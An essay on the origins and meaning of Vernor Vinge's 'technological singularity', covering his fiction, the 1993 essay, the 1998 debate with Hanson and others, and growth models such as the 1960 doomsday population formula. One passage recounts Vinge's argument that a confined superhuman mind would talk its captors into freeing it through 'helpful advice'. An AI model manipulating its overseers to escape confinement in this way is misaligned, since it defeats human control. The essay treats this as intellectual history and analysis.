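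At the end, a general named Pederson argues against ever trying the technique on a human, because "we can't outthink that which, by definition, is smarter than we". He then learns that the Soviets have wired a dog to a computer, and that one of their leaders plans to be next. He concludes that the Americans must go first, and that the world "would soon be unimaginably different". Earlier inventions had each changed the world, but this one would make people better at inventing. Good made much the same point about machines in his 1965 paper, and also used the word "unimaginable".

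Even in this story, Vinge had to write a mind cleverer than his own. For most of it, Norman's advantage is memory, which Vinge shows with truck specifications and missile coordinates that any author can look up or invent. When Norman has to reason better than the humans around him, Vinge leaves out the reasoning. Details "seemed to crystallize into an idea", and Norman knows "without any specific reason" that the Soviets are stronger than they look. Norman is also easy for a human reader to follow because he has the emotional maturity of a nine-year-old and takes his escape plans from adventure novels.

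### Campbell's letter

Vinge never wrote the sequel about the first amplified human, but he says he once tried "something similar". Campbell turned it down in a letter that began "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge doesn't date the letter, but it can't be later than 1971, when Campbell died.

Other versions are in circulation. The web page *YouCannotWriteThatStory* has Campbell adding that he couldn't write the story either, and suggests that he may have meant "You can't *sell* that story", at least not to him. Vinge's version is better evidence, since he received the letter, but he quotes only its opening words. We have to infer Campbell's reasons from the moral Vinge drew, which was to keep supermen offstage, or to show them as children or in disguise. Vinge adds another possibility that Campbell "never mentioned" to him, a senile superman, which suggests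 that the rest of the list came at least partly from Campbell. All of these devices let the writer avoid showing the superior thinking.

To write out a character's thoughts, an author must first think of them or find someone else who has. A novelist can write that the heroine proved a famous conjecture, for example, but can't include her proof unless somebody has found it.

Authors can create characters cleverer than themselves, up to a point. A crime novelist can choose the murderer first and then plant the clues, so that the detective solves in a minute a case that took the author months to build. Authors can also ask experts. But these methods only produce thoughts that some human could have had, given enough time, so they don't help an author portray a mind whose thoughts no human could ever have.

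A superhuman character's results are easier to write about than its thoughts. An author can say that a superhuman doctor cured cancer without explaining how. But plots depend on what characters decide to do, and when a character is superhuman, the author has to guess what a mind better than their own would decide.

In *If We Can't Imagine Human Superintelligence, Can We Describe It in Fiction* (Classics of Science Fiction, 2025), James Wallace Harris calls Campbell's objection silly. Campbell had published stories about space travel decades before NASA existed, about atomic bombs before 1945, and about superhumans, including A. E. van Vogt's *Slan*.

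The comparison with space travel doesn't work very well, because a writer can describe a flight to the Moon without designing a working rocket but can't show a character's reasoning on the page without working it out. *Slan* is a better example, and it shows that Campbell didn't object to every kind of superhuman character.

Most of Harris's other examples stay close to the human range. In *Flowers for Algernon*, an operation raises Charlie Gordon to what Harris describes as the maximum of current human skills. The new humans in Nancy Kress's *Beggars in Spain* mainly need less sleep, which gives them more time to learn and work. Arthur C. Clarke went much further in *Childhood's End* and *2001*, and Harris concedes that Clarke's new humans are "almost impossible to imagine". The examples are consistent with a narrower version of Campbell's rule, in which writers can portray improved humans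 from the inside but have to portray minds far above their own from the outside. J. D. Beresford had taken the outside view early in the twentieth century in *The Hampdenshire Wonder*. The wonder is a boy, and Chiang points out in *Ted Chiang on Superintelligence and Its Discontents in J.D. Beresford's Innovative Work* that the narrator is a journalist who had meant to write about the boy's father, a famous cricketer.

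### From one character to a whole world

Vinge kept returning to the subject. SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor* describes the heroine of his first novel, *Grimm's World* (1969), as a misfit because of her unprecedented intelligence. But Vinge placed her on a primitive planet, where she has little technology to work with.

His novella "True Names" appeared in 1981, though Leggiere (1998), in *True Names...And Other Dangers*, dates the writing to 1979. Its characters are hackers who meet in a shared virtual world and hide their real names from the government and from one another. According to Salon's *Vernor Vinge, online prophet*, they battle a malign artificial intelligence for control of a worldwide computer network. The hero, Mr. Slippery, gains a vastly enlarged mind, and Vinge describes his former human self as "an insect wandering in the cathedral his mind had become". The comparison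 conveys the size of the new mind but not what it is thinking.

Real technology was also catching up with Vinge's fiction. He told Salon that in the early 1960s a writer could easily have ideas that wouldn't come true for twenty or thirty years. When "True Names" was new, a friend told him it was "too far out". Four years later she reread it and found it "really too conventional".

To write hard science fiction, the kind Vinge preferred, a writer extends a technical trend and works out how people would live with the result. The writer may get this wrong, but at least knows roughly what people want and how they think. If the trend leads to minds smarter than people, those minds will make the later inventions and the important decisions, so the whole setting depends on thoughts the writer can't have. Campbell's advice to keep the superman offstage doesn't help much then, because everything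 the writer describes is still the superman's work.

In *The Collected Stories*, Vinge describes trying "a straightforward extrapolation of technology" and finding himself "precipitated over an abyss". He says a bright person like Mark Twain could have predicted television, but a dog never could. Harris also uses a dog, but draws nearly the opposite lesson. He grants that a dog may not comprehend a human reading a book, but he is sure that dogs understand a lot about people in their own way, perhaps including things people haven't noticed about themselves. The remarks are compatible, since a dog may know its owner's habits well and still have no idea what the owner will invent.

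The difficulty ruled out the stories Vinge most wanted to tell. In a 2003 interview with Blaschke, in *Vernor Vinge*, he said he liked sweeping stories about interstellar or at least interplanetary empires. He now expected such empires to come after the human era, which he found sad, "since the present-day audience and I are not post-human".

### The 1982 panel

Vinge told Blaschke that he first used "singularity" in this sense in 1982, on a panel at the annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence at Carnegie-Mellon University. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* quotes a similar account he had given to the magazine *Locus* in January 2001. In it, he said it occurred to him on the panel that things would be very different soon after anyone built a human-equivalent intelligence. Because "the creative impetus would not be from us", the result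 would be "in some sense unknowable".

The two accounts agree, but both are Vinge's own memories from about twenty years later. A recording, a transcript or an audience member's notes would settle what he said and how he explained the word, but he mentions none in either account. The 2003 interview also contains a small inconsistency, as he later speaks of his ideas "since 1981". None of this is a reason to doubt that he was on the panel or used the word there, and the column printed the following January makes the date plausible. But the only evidence that he used the exact phrase "technological singularity" on the panel is his own recollection to *Locus*.

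Vinge's audience might well have known his fiction. The historian Abbate credits "True Names" with inspiring a generation of computer scientists to think about life online in new ways. Vinge also taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University.

### The *Omni* column

The earliest printed use that the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction has found is in the January 1983 issue of *Omni*, a popular magazine of science and science fiction. Vinge wrote about 900 words for its opinion column, "First Word". In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, Vinge calls the piece "My first in-print fling at the Singularity". Socrates (2012), in *When Vernor Vinge Coined the Technological Singularity*, published a scan of the page and described it as the first use of the term in its modern sense. If Vinge remembered the panel correctly, it was only the first use in print.

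In the central passage, Vinge predicts, "We will soon create intelligences greater than our own." He writes "intelligences" rather than "machines", so the prediction also covers amplified humans like the one in his unwritten sequel. When this happens, he continues, human history will have reached "a kind of singularity", a transition in intellect "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time" at the centre of a black hole. The world will then pass "far beyond our understanding".

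Vinge's image is of the gravitational singularity itself, and he doesn't mention the event horizon. Readers often remember the comparison as being to the horizon, perhaps because "impenetrable" suggests a barrier. For example, Brand (1999) correctly explains the difference between the two in *The Singularity*, but a few paragraphs later describes the coming decades as lying "beyond the imagined event horizon".

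Vinge used "singularity" for the arrival of creatures smarter than humans, after which "the human race will no longer be at center stage". He mentions no quantity that grows without limit in this passage. In *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, More quotes him as saying that his use of the word "is not meant to imply that some variable blows up to infinity".

He then says he believes the singularity "already haunts a number of science-fiction writers", because it makes realistic extrapolation to an interstellar future impossible. He doesn't name any of these writers. In his 1993 essay *Technological Singularity*, he would describe them as feeling "an opaque wall across the future".

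To set a story more than a century ahead, Vinge says, a writer needs "a nuclear war in between", so that the world remains intelligible. A big enough war would destroy the industry that was about to produce superhuman minds, and the survivors would still be people whom readers could understand. Vinge made the same point to Blaschke twenty years later, when he listed an "incredibly big disaster" among the obvious ways round the problem. Such a disaster sets civilisation back, and the writer can then describe a mixture of old and new technology. His next novel, *The Peace War* (1984), is an adventure story set after a holocaust.

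### Had Vinge read Ulam or Good?

Ulam had written in 1958 of "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Vinge wrote in his column of "a kind of singularity" in "human history". The phrases are similar enough that Vinge may have borrowed from Ulam, but no source settles whether he did.

Vinge's later remarks suggest that he found both predecessors after 1983. He told *Locus* that when NASA invited him to give a talk in 1992 or 1993, he wrote an essay in which he "also tried to look at precursors", and he then immediately mentioned Ulam's obituary of von Neumann. He told Blaschke he had "discovered" that Good had written a paper that did "a very clear-cut job with these ideas". But he doesn't say when he first read either text, and he may already have known of one or both when he went looking for precursors.

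Vinge didn't need to get the word from Ulam. He had a doctorate in mathematics, and his supervisor, Stefan Warschawski, worked in complex analysis, which includes the study of poles and essential singularities. But the image in the column comes from physics. When Blaschke asked whether the concept owed more to mathematics or to science fiction, Vinge couldn't say, and he claimed no special authority from his mathematical training.

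In *The Collected Stories*, Vinge writes that he had come to see his outlook in the 1960s as a product of ideas that Good and others "had put into the air", which he could have absorbed without reading the original paper. He also names the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, who had written about amplifying intelligence in the 1950s, and J. C. R. Licklider, who published a well-known paper on "man-computer symbiosis" in 1960. In "Bookworm, Run!" the scientist who wired up the chimpanzee defends his project as a "human-computer symbiosis".

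Vinge told *Locus* that he and von Neumann both expected an unknowable situation, but that for him the fundamental reason was that technology "creates something that is smarter than human". This was generous to von Neumann, because Ulam wrote only that human affairs as people know them could not continue. Vinge's column links the word to an unknowable future much more clearly than the obituary does.

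### An empty Earth

*Marooned in Realtime* (1986), the sequel to *The Peace War*, is a murder mystery set in the far future. Its plot depends on the "bobble", a sealed field inside which time stands still, so people who spend a thousand years in one come out no older. Several groups emerge from bobbles after about 2250 to find the cities in ruins and everyone else gone.

The survivors try to reconstruct what happened and, as Brand tells it, find that each advance in technology had sped up the next. Innovations that once took years came in months and then days, until the record stops. According to Ramshackle Vampire's *Vinge's Road to the Singularity* (2012), one group of slightly superhuman people early in the twenty-third century had learned to distil antimatter from the Sun and build a time machine, and two years later a slightly more advanced group found such projects boring.

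Two of the characters think that humanity became something far more intelligent and left for an existence that suited it better. Ramshackle Vampire takes this to be the explanation Vinge favours, though Vinge never confirms it. None of the characters he follows was present, so he never has to show the event or the minds it produced.

The bobbles alone wouldn't have solved Vinge's problem, because if the superhumans had stayed, the characters would have woken up in the kind of world he thought he couldn't describe. Because the superhumans are gone, he can write about ordinary people on an empty planet, with familiar motives and a murder to solve. He does approach the event through the people who came close to it, which fits his view that writers can at best "creep up on the Singularity, and hang ten at its edge", like a surfer with ten toes over the front of the board.

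The characters call the event the Singularity, but their explanation of the word doesn't mention a black hole, as the one in *Omni* did. Brand quotes it as "a place where extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied", followed by the statement that the new models "are beyond our intelligence". A better method might fix the failure of extrapolation, but the second part rules that out for humans. In *The Collected Stories*, Vinge reuses the sentence from the *Omni* column almost word for word, but replaces the black hole with the phrase about extrapolation.

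By then he no longer treated the problem as one for novelists. In a 1985 afterword, according to Brand, he predicted that the Singularity would really happen and that his readers would live to see it.

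## What did Vinge's 1993 essay claim, and why did it use this word?

In his 1993 essay, Vinge argued that technology would produce greater-than-human minds within about thirty years. These minds would drive progress so fast, and in such unfamiliar directions, that people would have to discard their models of the world. He thought "singularity" was a fair name for the event for this reason. Two years later he gave a stronger reason, saying that things beyond that point are "completely unknowable". When critics challenged him in 1998, he defended a milder claim, though he still intuitively favoured the stronger one.

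### From faster hardware to a new reality

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, presented the argument for VISION-21, a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute sponsored that March. He listed four ways in which technology might produce superhuman intelligence:

1. Engineers build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
2. A large computer network "wakes up", together with its users, as a single superhuman entity.
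3. The links between people and computers become so close that the users count as superhumanly intelligent.
4. Biologists find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

Vinge saw having several routes as a reason for confidence, since any one would be enough. But he also noted that every route except the biological one depends largely on better hardware. If computers stopped improving, those three would probably stall together.

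Vinge based his forecast mainly on the steady improvement of hardware over the previous decades. Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. Vinge therefore gave dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. It did not come by 2005, and 2030 is still four years away.

The forecast also depended on how much computing a brain does, which nobody knew. At a workshop in 1992, a minority of the participants thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more than most people believed, so the gap might be a factor of ten billion. If hardware doubles every eighteen months, closing the smaller gap takes about 15 years and closing the larger one about 50, which would be well after 2030. Vinge thought that if the larger figure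 was right, the singularity might never happen, because engineers might be unable to automate the increasingly complex work of design, and hardware would then level off soon after 2000.

In 1998 Vinge described another way the singularity could fail to happen, which he called "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". Moore's Law is the trend in which computer chips double in complexity every couple of years. Under the Counterpoint, the best possible software improves only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. Each doubling of the hardware would then add the same amount, so exponential growth in chip power would bring only slow, steady gains in what computers could do. Vinge didn't claim that this was true, but he thought that if no singularity had happened by 2050, people might use something like it to explain why.

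Vinge expected superhuman minds, if they appeared, to speed up progress. Animals adapt no faster than natural selection works, because each variation has to succeed or fail in the real world. Humans can test ideas in their heads and discard the bad ones, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would differ from humans as much as humans differ from the lower animals. They would also create still more intelligent minds, in less and less time. Vinge called this "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control". He thought that developments people had expected in a million years, if ever, would probably arrive in the next century.

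Vinge introduces the word here, saying he thinks it "fair to call this event a singularity" because it is "a point where our models must be discarded" and a different reality takes over. The essay doesn't repeat the black hole comparison from his *Omni* column or explain the name in any other way.

Vinge doesn't say which models would fail, or whether people could replace them with better ones. Speed alone wouldn't rule out replacements. People have never been able to forecast a million years of technology, and they would face something like that much within a century, but a patient historian could still make sense of the results afterwards. To support the stronger idea that humans couldn't understand the new world at all, Vinge needed minds that differ from human ones in more than speed.

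### The word from von Neumann, the runaway from Good

Vinge quotes Ulam's sentence about "some essential singularity" and credits the term to von Neumann, although Ulam never said which of them had used it. But he says von Neumann appears to be "still thinking of normal progress, not the creation of superhuman intellect". For Vinge, "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity", and without it he expects only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

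Vinge cites the biologist Gunther Stent on the glut. Stent's 1969 book *The Coming of the Golden Age* predicted an end to progress, nearly the opposite of Vinge's forecast. But according to Vinge, Stent also wrote that the development of transhuman intelligence would be enough to break his own projections.

Vinge also quotes Good's paragraph on the intelligence explosion, including the proviso about docility. He thinks Good missed a disturbing consequence, which is that people could no more use such a machine as their tool than rabbits or chimpanzees could use people as theirs. This is a fair criticism of the 1965 paragraph, which ends with a machine that tells people how to control it, but it is less fair to Good's work as a whole, because he had already raised the possibility in his 1958 lecture that the machines would exterminate the human race.

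By 1993 Vinge had been using "singularity" for about ten years, so he was tracing the word's history rather than borrowing it. Neither predecessor gave him an argument that the future would be unknowable.

### Fast minds and different minds

Vinge draws the distinction between weak and strong superhumanity while arguing that people could not keep control of superhuman machines. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed confining such machines, or building rules into them, so that people could examine their results and use them safely. Vinge thought that strict rules would make a machine less able than its unrestricted rivals, and that competition would therefore favour the dangerous kind.

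Vinge argues against confinement by asking the reader to imagine being locked in a house, with limited access to data and to captors who think a million times more slowly. He says that over a period of years the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to freedom. At that ratio, five years for the prisoner would feel like less than three minutes to the captors.

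Vinge calls this kind of superintelligence "weak superhumanity". The prisoner thinks as humans do, only faster. Vinge guesses that such a mind would "burn out" within a few weeks of outside time, though three weeks would give it more than 50,000 years of thinking. A human mind copied onto a fast computer would also be only weakly superhuman.

By "strong superhumanity", Vinge means more than a human-equivalent mind running faster. He admits that he can't say precisely what it would be like, but he illustrates the difference with a dog. He asks whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would gain any human insight from a thousand years of "doggy living", and allows that it might if somebody cleverly rewired the mind first.

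The claim that the future is unknowable depends on strong superhumanity. A weakly superhuman mathematician could produce proofs faster than anyone could read them, but each proof would consist of steps a human might have taken, so people could work through any one of them given enough time. A strongly superhuman mathematician might rely on ideas that no human could grasp at any speed, just as no dog could follow a human proof. The comparison with dogs illustrates such a gap, but it isn't evidence that a similar gap exists above the human mind, and the essay offers no other evidence for one.

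### "Completely unknowable"

In *Singular Visionary*, an interview for *Wired*, Kelly (1995) described a singularity as "the point at which a mathematical function goes infinite" and asked Vinge what that would mean for a culture.

In his answer, Vinge ignored the infinity. He called his own vision "very narrow". He said that if people ever made machines as smart as humans, machines smarter than any human would probably follow soon afterwards, and that would be "the end of the human era". He then said the name was used because things are "completely unknowable beyond that point".

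Vinge's claim in the interview that no model could succeed is much stronger than the essay's claim that people's existing models fail. He didn't apply it consistently even in the same interview. When Kelly offered him an imaginary return ticket to any date, he chose fifty years ahead, because by then the singularity would either have happened or people would probably know in detail why it couldn't. He said that either way he would gain "good information" that might be profitable when he came back, although a visitor to a completely unknowable world would hardly expect to learn anything useful.

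### A mild claim and a strong one

Vinge gave his fullest explanation in 1998, when the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version of the idea for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Hanson thought conversations about the singularity ranged too widely to examine anything closely. Thirteen people commented, Vinge replied to each of them, and two weeks of open debate followed on a mailing list. Good was invited but did not contribute.

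In his replies, Vinge reduced his position to two points. He thought superhuman intelligence could plausibly be created if technical progress continued for "another few years", and he said it would lead to "forms of progress that are qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past".

Vinge said he had taken the word from general relativity and assumed it had come from mathematics before that. He wanted it to convey "a place where a smooth simple model fails" and people need a more complicated one. He denied that anything in his version becomes infinite. He had also meant to convey a "wall" or "prediction horizon", a time beyond which people can't usefully forecast.

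The two halves of this explanation mean different things. If a more complicated model replaces a simple one that fails, the future is still knowable, at least to whoever has the better model. That fits the essay's remark about discarding models, but it is a much weaker claim than what he had told Kelly. The wall is closer to the interview, but a wall can be temporary, since people may be able to forecast something once it is nearer.

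Vinge noticed that the criticism had changed. In earlier conversations, people had mostly doubted that anyone could make a machine with human-level intelligence. Now the most frequent objection was to his claim that superhumans would be unknowable. He answered by separating two versions of it:

| | What it says | How Vinge defended it |
|---|---|---|
| Mild unknowability claim | Progress and technology in a superhuman world would be different in kind from those of the past, and less knowable | He called it "still very credible" |
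| Strong unknowability claim | Humans can know nothing useful about such a world | His intuition supported it, but he had no "killer argument" |

The mild claim is that people could predict less about a superhuman world than they could about earlier technology. It could be true even if they could still predict a good deal. It would be hard to test, because people have often been bad at predicting ordinary technology, and Vinge didn't say how to measure the difference.

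Vinge said that a more "level-headed view" had seemed increasingly plausible to him over the previous five or ten years. If so, he already had doubts by 1993, two years before he told Kelly that things would be completely unknowable.

Vinge described a superhuman that people could imagine fairly easily. Most of what happens in a human mind is unconscious, and the self-aware part is probably small. A superhuman might likewise have a conscious self not much deeper than a person's, which made decisions using an extraordinarily good "intuition". Enormous amounts of information would feed that intuition without becoming conscious. The superhuman as a whole would be more creative and competent than any human, but a human might still understand the part that made the choices.

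Hanson complained that the word "unknowable" had become a mental block for many people, and asked Vinge to rebuke fans who used it to discourage analysis. Vinge didn't rebuke them, but he said he liked speculating about superhumans. He thought such speculation would be "a matter of life and death" if the transition turned out to be slow. Hanson wrote in the debate that Vinge had mostly convinced him that "unknowable" wasn't meant literally, "though he for some reason still likes to use that word".

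He went on using it. In 2003 he told Blaschke that the event "qualifies for the name" because the world afterwards is "intrinsically unknowable to people on our side". *Non-Singularity scenarios*, Brand's summary of a talk Vinge gave in 2007, also describes the other side as unknowable. Vinge told the magazine Reason that events beyond the singularity were as unimaginable to humans "as opera is to a flatworm". He tended to use the strong wording when he had a sentence or two to explain the idea to a general audience, and the mild wording when he was answering critics. This may be why the strong version is so much better known.

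### Which part defines the event?

One of the thirteen commentators was the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who pointed out that people were using "the singularity" for at least three things. More and Vita-More (2013), in *The Transhumanist Reader*, reprinted his definitions:

- Verticality is a time at which technological development becomes extremely fast.
- Superintelligence is the creation of superhuman artificial intelligence.
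- Unpredictability is a time beyond which people can predict nothing, "except maybe what we can deduce directly from physics".

Vinge seemed to believe all three, but Bostrom couldn't tell which belonged to the definition. Suppose progress becomes extremely fast and somebody creates a superintelligence, but people can still predict what happens next. Bostrom asked whether that would mean there had been no singularity, or that there had been one and Vinge was wrong about its nature. He called this a purely verbal question, but he thought people would talk past one another without an answer.

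Vinge thought a singularity required superhuman intelligence, not just fast progress. In the essay, he set aside von Neumann's idea of accelerating technology because it did not involve superhuman minds. In 1998, he agreed with Bostrom that nanotechnology (building things with molecular precision) would not lead to a singularity without superintelligence, because the tools and design problems would become so complex that progress would level off.

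Vinge doesn't seem to have thought that superhuman minds had to bring very fast progress either. He told Bostrom that Verticality was "just a plausible side effect" of creating them, and that he hoped for a slow transition because it would be much safer. One passage in the essay suggests otherwise, since he calls "the intellectual runaway" the essence of the Singularity, though a few pages earlier he had called superhumanity its essence. But neither of the two points in his 1998 summary requires fast progress after superhuman minds appear.

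Vinge argued for the side effect by comparing it with evolution, a comparison he repeated in the debate. Natural selection tests ideas in the world, humans test them faster in their heads, and machines would test them faster still. Hanson took this to mean that progress speeds up with the speed of the processors involved, and he raised two objections. Progress had sped up greatly over the last hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and computers had become vastly faster over the last century without much increase in the rate of economic growth. The evidence from computers is weaker, since in 1998 they still did only a small part of the world's thinking. The evidence from brains is harder to dismiss because it shows that something other than processor speed can drive progress, such as a larger population or better ways of sharing ideas.

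Hanson thought the real disagreement was about timing. Most thoughtful people, he said, would accept that humanity's descendants might create superhuman AI within a billion years, and that their world would be very hard for us to envision. Vinge's claim was radical because he expected superhuman AI within decades and the unimaginable world a few years later. If Verticality is only a side effect, though, the definition leaves out the radical part. By the end of the debate, Hanson had decided that Vinge meant little more than that big changes would come with superhumans.

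It is harder to tell whether unpredictability belongs to Vinge's concept. The second of his two points is a mild form of it, so in 1998 he still counted it as part of the concept. But he left it out when he stated a definition. Danaylov (2012), in *The Singularity and Schools*, quotes him as defining the event as "superhuman intelligence", whether people develop it or become it. Vinge then adds that "Singularity" is a very good term for it "in the sense of vast and unknowable change". He had followed the same order in the *Wired* interview, first describing the event and then explaining its name.

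If superhuman minds turned out to be predictable, Vinge's event would still have happened, but he would have named it after a property it didn't have. Antoine Lavoisier made a similar mistake when he named oxygen from the Greek for "acid-former", because he believed that all acids contained it. Chemists later found acids without oxygen, such as hydrochloric acid, but kept the name. This view of Vinge's event is one of the two answers Bostrom offered, and it fits Vinge's remark that superhumanity is the essence. Bostrom thought it unfortunate that some people had made Unpredictability a defining feature.

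### Predictions about an unknowable era

The 1993 essay is subtitled *How to Survive in the Post-Human Era*, and much of it describes that era. Vinge writes that "our best guesses about the post-Singularity world" will come from thinking about strong superhumanity, the kind he found hardest to describe, and he then makes quite a few guesses himself.

Vinge expected the new minds to communicate at varying bandwidths, including rates far higher than speech or writing allows. They could copy and merge pieces of themselves, and a single self could grow or shrink to suit the problem it was working on. A strongly superhuman mind would probably consist of many very competent parts. Human-equivalent minds would still have work, some as components of larger minds, and some of these might have a single-minded dedication that would put a person "in a mental hospital in our era".

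Vinge also thought that people might become immortal, but not without changing. After a few thousand years, a mind that never grew would resemble a repeating tape loop. To last indefinitely it would have to keep growing, and he wondered what fellow-feeling it could then have for the person it had once been.

Vinge thought the new era would be too different to fit the usual ideas of good and evil, which assume separate, unchanging minds with only narrow channels between them. But he believed some notions of ethics would still apply. He mentioned a "Meta-Golden Rule", which he remembered as Good's, under which people would treat their inferiors as they would like their superiors to treat them. He also suggested that rules for telling oneself from others might depend on the bandwidth between minds.

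In giving practical advice, Vinge assumed that people can know something about what follows the Singularity. He believed nobody could prevent it if it was possible, but he compared it to an avalanche, which small things can trigger, and said that people were free to set the initial conditions. He recommended more work on "intelligence amplification", the use of computers to extend human abilities. His examples included chess tournaments for teams of humans and computers, and ways to use a network without sitting at a desk. He had hoped this route would be safer than artificial intelligence but ended up unsure, partly because amplified humans might form "a rather sinister elite" and would still be shaped by millions of years of competitive evolution.

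Vinge hedges most of these predictions with words such as "likely" and "might", and bases several of them on analogies. They describe the general form of a superhuman world, with very little detail about particular inventions or events. They are all consistent with the mild unknowability claim, but someone who thought that world completely unknowable would have no grounds for making any of them, or for preferring one set of initial conditions to another.

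In the 1995 interview, Vinge also used the singularity to explain Fermi's paradox, the puzzle of why astronomers have found no sign of other civilisations. He said that perhaps civilisations become so weird that nobody can interact with them. This is also a prediction, because it implies that superhuman civilisations leave no traces that humans would recognise. By 1998 he thought self-destruction would be a better explanation.

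The clearest example is a short essay Vinge wrote for a British science fiction convention in 1996. He says the Post-Human era is "in a sense" beyond human knowing, because its major players will be like gods compared with people, but he then spends a long paragraph describing it. He imagines a worldwide network of billions of minds, many of them superhuman, that trade knowledge much as bacteria trade genes. The losers of a competition would keep contributing what they knew, and large minds would form to work on a hard problem and then break up into smaller ones. When Vinge attached the essay to his 1998 replies, he introduced it as one "possible flavor of unknowability", and added "[sic]" and a smiley.

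## Does the comparison with mathematics and physics hold?

The comparison holds only loosely. Vinge's prediction doesn't require anything to become infinite, and a quantity growing toward infinity can be predictable all the way there. His image of a future that people can't see into is closer to an event horizon than to a singularity. But the limit of foresight depends on who is predicting and when, whereas a black hole's event horizon is the same for every outside observer.

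### Growth that feeds on itself

One equation covers many of the courses an intelligence explosion could take:

dI/dt = c·I^p

I is the machines' ability, on any chosen scale, and dI/dt is how fast it improves. The constant c sets the overall pace, and the exponent p determines how much a gain in ability speeds up further gains. When ability doubles, the speed of improvement rises by about 40 per cent if p = 0.5, doubles if p = 1, and quadruples if p = 2.

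Suppose ability starts at 1 and c is 0.1 a year. All three curves then start out growing at 10 per cent a year.

| Years | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.24 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.72 | infinite |

If p is greater than 1, ability becomes infinite after 1/(c(p − 1)) years. That is 10 years for p = 2, 100 years for p = 1.1 and 1,000 years for p = 1.01. If p is 1 or less, ability never becomes infinite. The two cases would be hard to tell apart from early measurements, because after ten years ability is 2.73 if p = 1.01 and 2.70 if p = 0.99.

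Hanson's 1998 comments on Vinge suggest where p = 2 could come from. He wrote that some people imagine an engineer whose task is to make itself 1 per cent smarter, and assume that the task stays equally hard. An engineer twice as smart would then finish the task twice as often, and each 1 per cent gain would be twice as large, so it would improve four times as fast. Hanson expected the task to get harder as the engineer used up the easy improvements. He pointed out that engineers had been getting better computers and software for decades, but Moore's Law hadn't sped up.

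The p = 2 curve is exactly predictable until year 10. Anyone who knows c and p at the start can calculate that ability will reach 100 about five weeks before then. Small errors matter more as year 10 approaches. If the forecaster's value for c could be wrong by 1 per cent, the predicted end date could be wrong by about five weeks either way, but ability at 9.9 years could be anywhere from 50 to 10,000. The forecaster still knows roughly when ability will shoot up, but not how large it will be on a particular day just before then.

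A quantity can also be unpredictable without becoming infinite. Nobody can say exactly what the temperature in London will be at noon six months from now, but it will be finite.

### The day the population was due to become infinite

The best-known forecast of an infinity in human affairs was about people rather than machines. Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, published it in *Science* in November 1960 under the title "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026".

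In many animal populations, crowding slows growth because the animals compete for food. Von Foerster and his colleagues suggested that humans might be different because they communicate. A larger population can form larger coalitions, which cope better with nature, so the growth rate per person might rise with the number of people. This leads to the equation above, with p close to 2.

They collected 24 estimates of the world's population, from the time of Christ to the 1950s, and found that this formula fitted best:

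N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the number of people and t is the year. The typical deviation from the data was about 7 per cent. 2026.87 falls in mid-November 2026, but the margin of error was five and a half years either way. The population scientist Joel Cohen told *Newsweek* that the exact day was a joke, because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday (Gibbs 2026, *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*).

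According to the 1960 paper, Charlemagne could have used the formula and the evidence available in his time to predict doomsday to within 300 years. Elizabeth I could have come within 110 years and Napoleon within 30. The infinity was therefore supposed to be predictable more than a thousand years ahead, with steadily improving accuracy.

The table compares the formula with actual world population, in billions.

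| Year | Formula | Actual (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2015 | 15.5 | 7.4 |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 |

For about three decades the population was ahead of the formula. Stuart Umpleby published a follow-up, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", in *Science* in 1987. Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* notes that the population was still ahead in 1994, halfway to the date. The blog post *End of the world in 2026?* says the population and the formula diverged around 2000. On 13 November 2026 there were a little over eight billion people.

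Under the formula, the population growth rate should have risen from 1.5 per cent a year in 1960 to 2.1 per cent in 1980 and 3.7 per cent in 2000. Instead, it peaked at a little over 2 per cent in the late 1960s and fell to about 1.8 per cent by 1980. The feedback the formula assumed had already failed by then, although the total population stayed above the formula's prediction for another decade or more.

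The failure might not have surprised von Foerster. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, argues that von Foerster's paper was tongue-in-cheek and that he expected some limit to intervene. The paper proposed a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold the population steady by keeping families to just over two children. Birth rates did fall without one, mostly because people chose to have fewer children.

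In the 1998 discussion of Vinge's idea, the computer scientist Alexander Chislenko said that a "law" like the population formula just extends a trend without analysing its causes. He compared it to a calculation he once did with his son of how soon the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years. He also noticed that people had moved from population to energy use, then to space travel, then to computers, each time choosing a trend that was about to slow down. Vinge accepted the observation, but thought computing power deserved special attention because it was plausibly connected with the creation of superhuman intelligence.

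### Friction and ceilings

In the same discussion, the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford wrote that "every singularity can be made non-singular by a simple resistive term", and that such terms always exist. A resistive term is the part of an equation that represents whatever slows growth. Benford meant that nothing works perfectly, so breakdowns and failures of power or support would interrupt any runaway growth.

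*Verhulst correction to Doomsday model* applies this idea to the population formula. It multiplies growth by a factor that shrinks to zero as the population approaches a maximum. This removes the infinity, and the new curve can fit the recent data reasonably well.

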